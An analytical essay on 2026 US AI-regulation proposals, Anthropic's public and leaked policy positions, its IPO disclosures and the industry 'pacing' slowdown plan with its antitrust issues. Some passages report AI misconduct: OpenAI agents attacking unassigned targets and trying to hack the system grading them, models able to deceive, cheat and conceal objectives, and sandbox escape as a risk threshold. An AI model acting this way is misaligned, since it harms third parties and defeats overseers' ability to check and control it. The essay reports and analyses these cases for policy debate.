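By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to limit state AI laws without setting any federal rules in their place.

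| Bill | Main sponsor | Who evaluates models | Binding safety standards | Most demanding feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organizations | No | Government power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, California Democrat | Independent organizations | Yes | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Yes | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

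The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, but it no longer includes the preemption that made the July version attractive to companies. Obernolte led the July version but is not formally on the new one. MONITOR is a licensing law, and Hashim and colleagues say it in effect formalizes what the Trump administration was already doing. It should therefore shock the leading developers less than licensing would have in 2023.

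SAFE AI goes furthest and is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. She said it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards, and Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the inputs used to develop it. Compute is the main input, so the bill could cap what Nvidia's best customers buy. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

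Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the chances of all three bills, but Trump could still veto them. The companies' positions are less clear. Early in December, Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", a goal that fits any of the bills. Brockman had already given $50 million to a network that wanted light standards that would replace state laws.

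Politico published a leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill on October 16. The draft resembled the weak ceiling in the first table more than any of the three proposals does. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the draft would have preempted California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier-model laws, as the July version of FRONTIER would have. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could not have set standards for them or for the models. The department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model.

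Hashim grants that the draft was better than FRONTIER on company security and on models that escape containment. The court requirement also makes sense for a company that the government had in effect shut down four months earlier, and someone can fear both superintelligence and an arbitrary president. It is harder to find a safety reason for giving up the state laws in exchange for standards that no agency could raise as the technology improved. Amodei had refused to give up state laws for nothing in June 2025, but by October 2026 his company was prepared to do so for fairly little, when it was far more valuable and its leaders said the danger was much closer. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

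## Anthropic's call for binding rules and what it costs the company

The Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October 2026 was a private version of a proposal the company had already made publicly. On June 10, Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, going beyond the transparency laws his company had supported until then. Two days later, the government forced Anthropic to take two of its models off the market. We can therefore compare the June proposal with the October draft to see what the company asked for before and after the government used such a power against it.

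### The June proposal

Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Outside experts would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

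The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected. Developers would also have to protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, regularly attack their own defenses to find weaknesses, and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, and might then need stricter rules.

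Anthropic published a longer framework the same day as the essay and summarized it on a page also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework's rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

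The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, and the best models had already reached it by 2024. Researchers estimate training compute by multiplying a model's active parameters by its training tokens and then by six. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.3×10^24, a third of the threshold. Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, comes to about 1.8×10^25. Nvidia easily meets the financial conditions, so the framework would regulate it as a developer if it trained another model that large.

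Amodei wrote that he hadn't asked for binding rules earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have targeted the wrong ones. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance work. He gave this as the reason for his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He changed his mind in 2026 mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

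He also listed Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped pass, so the company had come to accept the yearly audits that had worried it in SB 1047. It could afford the audits far more easily than in 2024.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the argument intensified in August. Another investor, Gavin Baker, said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker had heard this secondhand, and an Anthropic executive called it "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks then warned that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans line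 up for driver's licenses. He argued that American models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers carried on without such delays.

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, had made a fuller version of the charge in July in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compared Amodei to a maker of patented drugs who designs an approval process so expensive that no generic drug can get through it. He argued that only rich companies could pay for the tests and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with the rules. Businesses that relied on free open-weight models would then have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Miller saw Amodei's support for chip controls as part of the same strategy.

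Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. The thresholds support him on start-ups, since Miller's ten-person company would need $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget before any of the framework applied to it.

A mid-sized developer has more reason to complain. Suppose testing, audits and reporting cost every covered company $20 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend 0.03% at its third-quarter revenue pace. Security could widen the gap, because protecting model weights from professional spies is expensive even for a company with few customers. So the rules could raise costs for some competitors, but these would be substantial companies, not start-ups.

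The critics are also right that most of the rules resemble what Anthropic already does. California and New York law already required safety frameworks and reports on individual models. The framework would add regular reports on a company's overall risks and a published independent review. By August Anthropic was producing such reports, and the independent evaluator METR was reviewing them. This doesn't tell us much about motive, since a company would recommend its own practices to everyone whether it sincerely thought they were right or wanted an advantage.

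The proposal to let the government block dangerous AI is more informative because it doesn't match what anyone already does, and the company with the most capable models has the most to lose from it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of locking in its dominance.

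Open-weight developers have the best case against the framework. Since they can't recall a model, a regulator with the power to reverse releases would have to be much surer that an open-weight model is safe before allowing it. Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but his essay doesn't explain how their developers could comply. Models below the threshold, including V3, would have been exempt. A strict regulator could in effect ban open-weight releases above the threshold, which would benefit Anthropic.

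Sacks's warning about queues is also partly fair. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Amodei complained in the same essay that American and European drug regulators spend seven to eight years on a new drug, and that AI would overload them. But he was asking for tests of four specific dangers, which is a much narrower job than certifying an airplane. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is somewhat weak because a restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier developer, but it does show that licensing and competition can coexist.

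The remaining accusation is that Anthropic's warnings about AI serve as advertising. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, nine days before the essay, that it had confidentially filed for a share sale, so it had a reason to impress investors. Amodei wrote that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. In August he said a fairer criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

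Baker's complaint was nearly the opposite of the advertising theory. He blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and so increasing opposition to data centers. Both effects are possible, because a frightening model may impress a bank's security department and also alarm the public. But Anthropic needs data centers as much as its competitors do, so scaring the public to advertise its models would also harm its own business. Sacks and Baker aren't neutral either, since technology investors generally gain from light rules.

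### The withdrawal of June 12 and the leaked bill

On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1 after negotiating with the government. Kahn describes the measure as restricting foreign access to one of the models, Fable 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because a company that can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have to block everyone to comply.

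*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government was already licensing models in practice. Officially, the government had only a voluntary scheme, under which developers would show it their best models up to 30 days before release.

The withdrawal probably cost Anthropic less than $2.4 billion in immediate revenue. In May its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $2.4 billion every 19 days, and the two models can have earned only part of that. Customers who lost access may also have moved to a competitor for good, or learned not to depend on one supplier.

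Amodei could object to the export control order without contradicting his essay, where he had asked for outside testing, a government power limited to four risks, and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The order included none of these. He published those conditions before the order, perhaps because his company had already been fighting the Defense Department for months.

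Anthropic didn't withdraw its proposal afterward. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the draft bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the two documents differ on the most important points.

| Question | Public framework, June 2026 | Private draft, October 2026 |
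|---|---|---|
| What justifies blocking a model? | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Who decides? | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who sets standards for evaluators? | Governments and industry | Nobody |
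| When can federal law replace state laws? | When it is at least as strong as the framework | As soon as the bill becomes law |

The figure of 50 people attracted mockery, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the thresholds match California's existing laws. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. Suppose an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The harm would be foreseeable, but Commerce might struggle to prove it was imminent if nobody knew of an amateur trying to make one.

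The court would also have to weigh how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market, according to Hashim. The draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

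Anthropic's experience in June also explains why the draft barred agencies other than Commerce from suspending a model. It may explain why the draft had no official standards too, because the department that would have written them had pulled Anthropic's models. But such a rigid bill conflicts with Amodei's own reason for caution about SB 1047, that lawmakers can't easily update a fixed law when the risks change.

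After four months, Anthropic still supported blocking dangerous models, but it wanted a much weaker version of the idea. Its draft would have subjected both Anthropic and its competitors to less government control than the June framework. This should have surprised critics who expected Anthropic to write rules that would crush smaller companies, because the draft looks more like an ordinary company's attempt to limit regulation.

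### What Anthropic gave up, and what it took back

The losses Anthropic accepts are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements. The clearest example with a dollar figure is its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year when it cut them off, so a loss of $200 million would have been 4% of revenue, a real sacrifice for a growing company.

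In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the department named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can also keep military contractors from using a supplier. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

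The defense contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 for each year of the contract. The bigger danger was that other customers would stay away. They mostly didn't, and annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by August. But Amodei couldn't have known that in February, when he risked a fight with his own government over two restrictions that his competitors were free to drop.

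The dispute is therefore good evidence that the company's leaders will sometimes put a principle ahead of money. The principle was more about what governments might do with AI that obeys them than about superintelligence. Much of the June essay is about the same concern. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit researchers who shared it.

The damage to relations with the White House is harder to measure. Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", and in September he sarcastically called Amodei a "perfect little angel". Yet *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the two men had a private dinner that same month. By then the company was too important for the administration to simply shun it.

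In February 2026, the same month as its break with the Defense Department, Anthropic gave up one of its most important safety promises, its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 had committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind in 2023 too, and Amodei's argument in January 2026 that somebody else would build the technology anyway was equally true when Anthropic made the promise. But by 2026 the company was worth about a hundred times as much and its models were much closer to the dangerous abilities in question, so it was far more likely to have to keep the promise, and doing so would cost far more.

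Anthropic did not slow down while it asked for rules that might slow everyone. It kept releasing frontier models in 2026, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, which is consistent with its view that careful developers should be among the leaders.

In November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. This acceleration was one of the four dangers in the June framework, and understating it made the company look safer than it was.

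METR could find the error only because Anthropic gave it access to internal data, which no law required. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions left the public to take METR's word for much of the finding. The episode is a good argument for the independent evaluators Anthropic wants, and also for giving someone other than the developer the final say over what those evaluators can publish.

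### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1, the public filing for its share sale, is more likely to include remote risks than to omit serious ones, because a company can get into legal trouble for hiding a risk from investors but seldom for mentioning a remote one. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it attributes to people inside and outside the company. It also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline. These warnings are more specific than standard legal caution, and a company that used fear only as advertising would be unlikely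 to tell investors that it might lose the ability to check its own product.

Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Shavell thought safety rules work better than lawsuits in that situation, so the filing undermines Huang's claim that existing law is sufficient.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the company for saying little in the filing about risks to everyone else. But securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so the omission is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders think. It would be fairer to compare the filing with what the company says elsewhere about its plans.

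Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that it won't slow down on its own, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic was therefore asking the government to guard against automated AI research while telling investors that its business depended on that research. A company can hold both positions honestly if it automates research because its competitors do, and wants a law that requires all of them to take precautions. But it will still have strong views about how much those precautions should slow the research down.

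Anthropic warned that rules it has advocated could increase its compliance burden or "slow our growth relative to competitors". It added that regulators had already used its disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than less open companies. This suggests that Anthropic did not expect the rules to hurt its competitors more.

The passage isn't conclusive, because Anthropic warns only that this "could" happen. A company that secretly planned to profit from regulation would also have little legal reason to reveal it, since investors rarely sue over unexpected profits. And as Salop and Scheffman showed, a rule can add to a company's costs and still raise its profits. The filing does show that Anthropic's lawyers considered the cost real enough to disclose.

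The company also disclosed how its politics might hurt its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and the return of export controls. Anthropic nevertheless told investors that it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy, though many of them would probably have liked a promise to be quieter.

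On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what current ones had done. Investors learned of the change nine days before the shares began trading. The amendment corrected the impression the August report had left, but only after an outsider had criticized that report.

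### The November statement

On November 18, the day before trading began, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using safety as a brand, weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

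The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting AI to develop faster. They agree that Anthropic is self-serving, but Soares's side thinks the company's proposals would restrain AI too little, while Verdon's side thinks they would restrain it too much.

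Some signatories also had a commercial interest. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open-weight models and which Nvidia had just agreed to buy. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had advised xAI. But most of the professors had nothing obvious to gain, and an accusation can be correct even when a competitor makes it.

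Three of the four accusations have solid support. Anthropic told investors that self-improving AI was central to its business, it dropped the pause commitments, and safety is plainly part of its brand. The fourth, self-serving lobbying, fits the October draft well but the June framework poorly, because a company that only wanted to protect itself would not have asked for the government to have the power to block its models.

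Anthropic's standing answer to such critics is in the constitution it published for Claude in January. There the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful companies should be at the frontier. Part of the bet, as Hashim describes it, is that a leading company has influence in Washington and can use it to argue for strong rules. Outsiders can judge this part by how Anthropic uses its influence, though they can't check what would have happened without the company. Its support for SB 315 counts in favor of the bet, and the draft it took to Congress counts against it.

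The statement had no visible effect on investors. Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Anthropic had told buyers in writing that it was campaigning for rules that might slow its growth, so they must have thought either that Congress wouldn't pass those rules or that the company could easily tolerate them.

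## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI development

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies, employees of the frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, in case the world ever needed them, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a chosen level of ability.

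The signers worried most that AI systems would start designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by competing even though all would be better off if everyone held back.

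More than 1,200 people had signed by July 29, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Of the 1,134 who signed on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google is many times larger than Anthropic, which suggests that people who fear AI tend to choose to work at Anthropic. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many signers wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. They therefore gave up little by signing, although they were supporting something that could one day reduce the value of their shares.

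### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, on September 12, Amodei asked for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

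In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and hack, so he thought researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. This is a sensible reason to change his mind, though Anthropic's value had also risen sharply over the same years.

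He proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. They would check how the company trained its models and test the finished ones. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, explains that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, except for redactions on security, legal, commercial and confidentiality grounds. Those exceptions are wide, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November findings showed.

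Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei modeled them on the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them, whereas an evaluator invited in by Anthropic can only publish. Amodei partly anticipated this objection by asking governments to require the same access at every frontier developer.

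Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. A law would cover every American frontier developer. In a footnote, he proposed a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the companies discuss certain safety matters. The limits would depend on what a model could do. If it could break out of an ordinary sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software, its developer would have to get its behavior certified before releasing it. He thought companies could get around a limit on training compute more easily than one based on capabilities.

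Nvidia would lose less from this system than from a limit on compute, because a developer waiting for a certificate could still buy chips to serve its customers and run safety tests. But a checkpoint before release would not have prevented OpenAI's breach in July, since one of the models involved was a research system that OpenAI never meant to release.

The last part of the plan concerned China. Amodei thought a ban on using AI to make bioweapons was feasible. He thought China might also agree to test models before release, though the agreement would be hard to enforce. He considered a limit on AI improving itself barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon. He argued that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as they led, so he wanted to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China and stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. Nvidia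 therefore stood to lose sales at home and abroad.

### What the endorsements left open

Parekh reports that by that night Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all publicly agreed with Amodei. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major labs. It was harder to agree on how much the industry should slow down, for how long and by whose measurements.

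Altman was the most active of the three. Two days after the essay appeared, he said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. According to Gonzalez, he said OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google. But he had been choosing his words carefully since the summer. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, relays notes from a conversation at the Capitol in July, when Altman told reporters "I wouldn't use the word deceleration" and preferred to speak of pacing. He was open to mandatory testing before release, but said that the "right version matters a lot". So his endorsement left open which version OpenAI would accept. (That same week he gave safety as the reason for postponing OpenAI's share sale.)

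Of the three, Musk had the longest public record of asking for a slowdown, having signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. His AI business, now part of SpaceX, trailed Anthropic and OpenAI, so a slowdown at the frontier would let it catch up. Musk's general support for a slowdown did not settle whether SpaceX would hold back a model of its own after catching up.

Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Google's parent company decides how much Google spends on compute and how many chips it sells to other developers. His agreement reflects his own view and doesn't commit the rest of the company to a smaller chip business.

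### The opposition of Huang, Sacks and Trump

On September 15, Amodei and Huang spoke on the same stage in San Francisco at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference. Stanciuc (2026), in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed them separately. Amodei asked the audience to imagine a carmaker that believes it has the industry's best safety record and hears that a competitor's car had an accident, perhaps because of its brakes. He thought the carmaker should also examine its own record. Huang said later in the program, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations."

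Huang thinks existing law is enough, and he accuses the developers of wanting relief from antitrust and product liability law. He was right that Amodei wanted antitrust relief, since Amodei had asked for a waiver, but wrong about product liability, at least in Amodei's case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that the country needs regulation "in addition to" liability. Amodei wrote this in November, after Huang's accusation, but his September plan did not require weaker liability either.

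Huang didn't address one problem with relying on existing law, which is that antitrust law discourages competitors from agreeing to slow down together. If Congress changes nothing, a worried company can either slow down alone and lose ground or keep going. Huang had said that summer that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. That is reasonable advice for a company with weak competitors, but the frontier developers have strong ones.

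Sacks's objection was about power. Since August he had been accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI" that would protect Anthropic, and a plan to limit everyone's progress could only have confirmed his suspicions. Trump dismissed the danger itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) says Washington called it a hoax. Trump's opposition mattered more than Huang's or Sacks's because only the government can pass a law, grant an antitrust waiver or make a deal with China.

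People who disagreed with Trump didn't necessarily side with Amodei. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called the president a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How a slowdown could pay the developers

A slowdown would hurt Nvidia if developers bought fewer chips, but the developers themselves could profit from it, as the following hypothetical example shows.

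Suppose two developers share a pool of profit worth 40, before paying for chips. Each can spend 10 or 6 on chips. If they spend the same amount, they split the pool evenly. If one spends more, its model is better and it gets 70% of the pool. The table shows developer A's profit after paying for chips.

| | B spends 10 | B spends 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 10** | 20 − 10 = 10 | 28 − 10 = 18 |
| **A spends 6** | 12 − 6 = 6 | 20 − 6 = 14 |

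Whatever B does, A earns 4 more by spending 10 than by spending 6. The same is true for B, so both spend 10 and each earns 10. If both spent 6, each would earn 14, but neither can risk spending 6 unless something binds the other to do the same. A pact would raise the developers' combined profit by 8 and cut the chip maker's sales by the same amount, from 20 to 12.

In this example, the developers would want a slowdown and the chip maker would oppose one, no matter how safe or dangerous AI was. But the example assumes that extra chips only move profit from one developer to the other. If better models also attract new customers, the pool grows. The pact saves the developers 8 in chip costs, so they lose from it if the extra spending would have increased the pool by more than 8, to above 48. If high spending by both enlarged the pool to 60, each would earn 20 without the pact and 14 with it.

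Anthropic's situation looks closer to the growing pool. Its annualized revenue rose about sevenfold in the first eight months of 2026, and it is hard to believe that customers would have paid that much for the models of 2025. Some of the growth surely came at OpenAI's expense, and some would have come anyway as businesses learned to use the models they had. Even so, a long slowdown was a bigger threat to a company growing that fast than its chip bills were.

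OpenAI is closer to the case in which the pool stays the same. It was still spending more than it earned, so a general limit might make its money last longer. But its investors were betting on later profits, which a slowdown would also delay.

The example also assumes that developers can spend less, which may not be true for years. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google require it to pay whether or not it uses the compute. If both developers in the example had already signed contracts to spend 10, a pact would save them nothing at first, and the chip maker would lose nothing. The developers might use the chips for other work, such as serving more customers or running the extra safety tests that Huang recommends.

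So the developers might gain or lose from pacing, depending on how long it lasted and what they did with their chips. Nvidia has little to gain in any of these cases, and it still has to pay for what it has ordered from its suppliers. Self-interest would therefore be enough to explain Huang's opposition, but it is only one possible explanation of Amodei's proposal.

### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

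American cigarette makers once faced a similar choice. In the 1960s they spent heavily on television and radio advertisements, largely to win smokers from one another. In July 1969, Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris told a Senate subcommittee that the companies would stop these advertisements by September 1970 if Congress protected their agreement from antitrust law. Broadcasters, who sold the airtime, wanted to phase out the advertisements by 1973.

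Congress instead banned the advertisements starting January 2, 1971, a date chosen so that broadcasters could still sell cigarette commercials during the New Year's Day football games. Some broadcasters sued to overturn the ban and lost. The same law gave cigarette makers something else they wanted by barring states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds.

According to Federal Trade Commission figures, cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. Broadcasters lost more than $200 million a year. Cigarette sales per adult fell about 7% between 1967 and 1970, but rose about 4% over the next three years. In *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991), the economist E. Woodrow Eckard found that companies' market shares became more stable and their profit margins rose after the ban.

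The end of cigarette commercials saved the cigarette makers money, and it also helped them by ending most of the free antismoking messages on the air. Since 1967, federal regulators had required stations that carried cigarette commercials to give free airtime to these messages, which seem to have worked. The companies made their offer after regulators had proposed a ban, so they may have been making the best of something they expected anyway. The savings didn't last. By 1975 the companies were spending $491 million a year, mostly on print, billboards and promotions, about as much as in 1970 after adjusting for inflation.

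Nvidia resembles the broadcasters because it supplies what the competitors use against each other. Like the cigarette makers, the developers are asking for antitrust protection so they can all hold back. If pacing works out as the cigarette advertising ban did, the developers will gain at first and then find something else to compete on, perhaps salaries or the price of access to their models.

But AI developers have more to lose by cutting back than cigarette makers did, because training compute improves a model and commercials didn't improve cigarettes. Cigarette makers were also denying at the time that smoking caused cancer, so their offer wasn't an admission of harm. Amodei, by contrast, tells customers and investors that his own product could lead to a catastrophe. The cigarette makers' record shows that companies can profit from a limit on competition, but we can't judge from it whether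 these developers are sincere.

### The antitrust waiver

Critics on the left and the right attacked the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried a headline quotation demanding that the developers stop pretending they needed the law suspended so they could "form a cartel".

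An agreement to slow development still carries legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But if competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. A good motive doesn't help much. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous.

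On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accused the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements, and described an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had helped their case by confirming that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

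The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew coordination might be illegal, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. By this reasoning, both asking for permission and acting without it count against a company. The plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of inventing their fears. They may well lose, because a public discussion of slowing down isn't necessarily an agreement, and it is unclear how much any of the companies had slowed by then. But they are asking for triple damages, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to say less.

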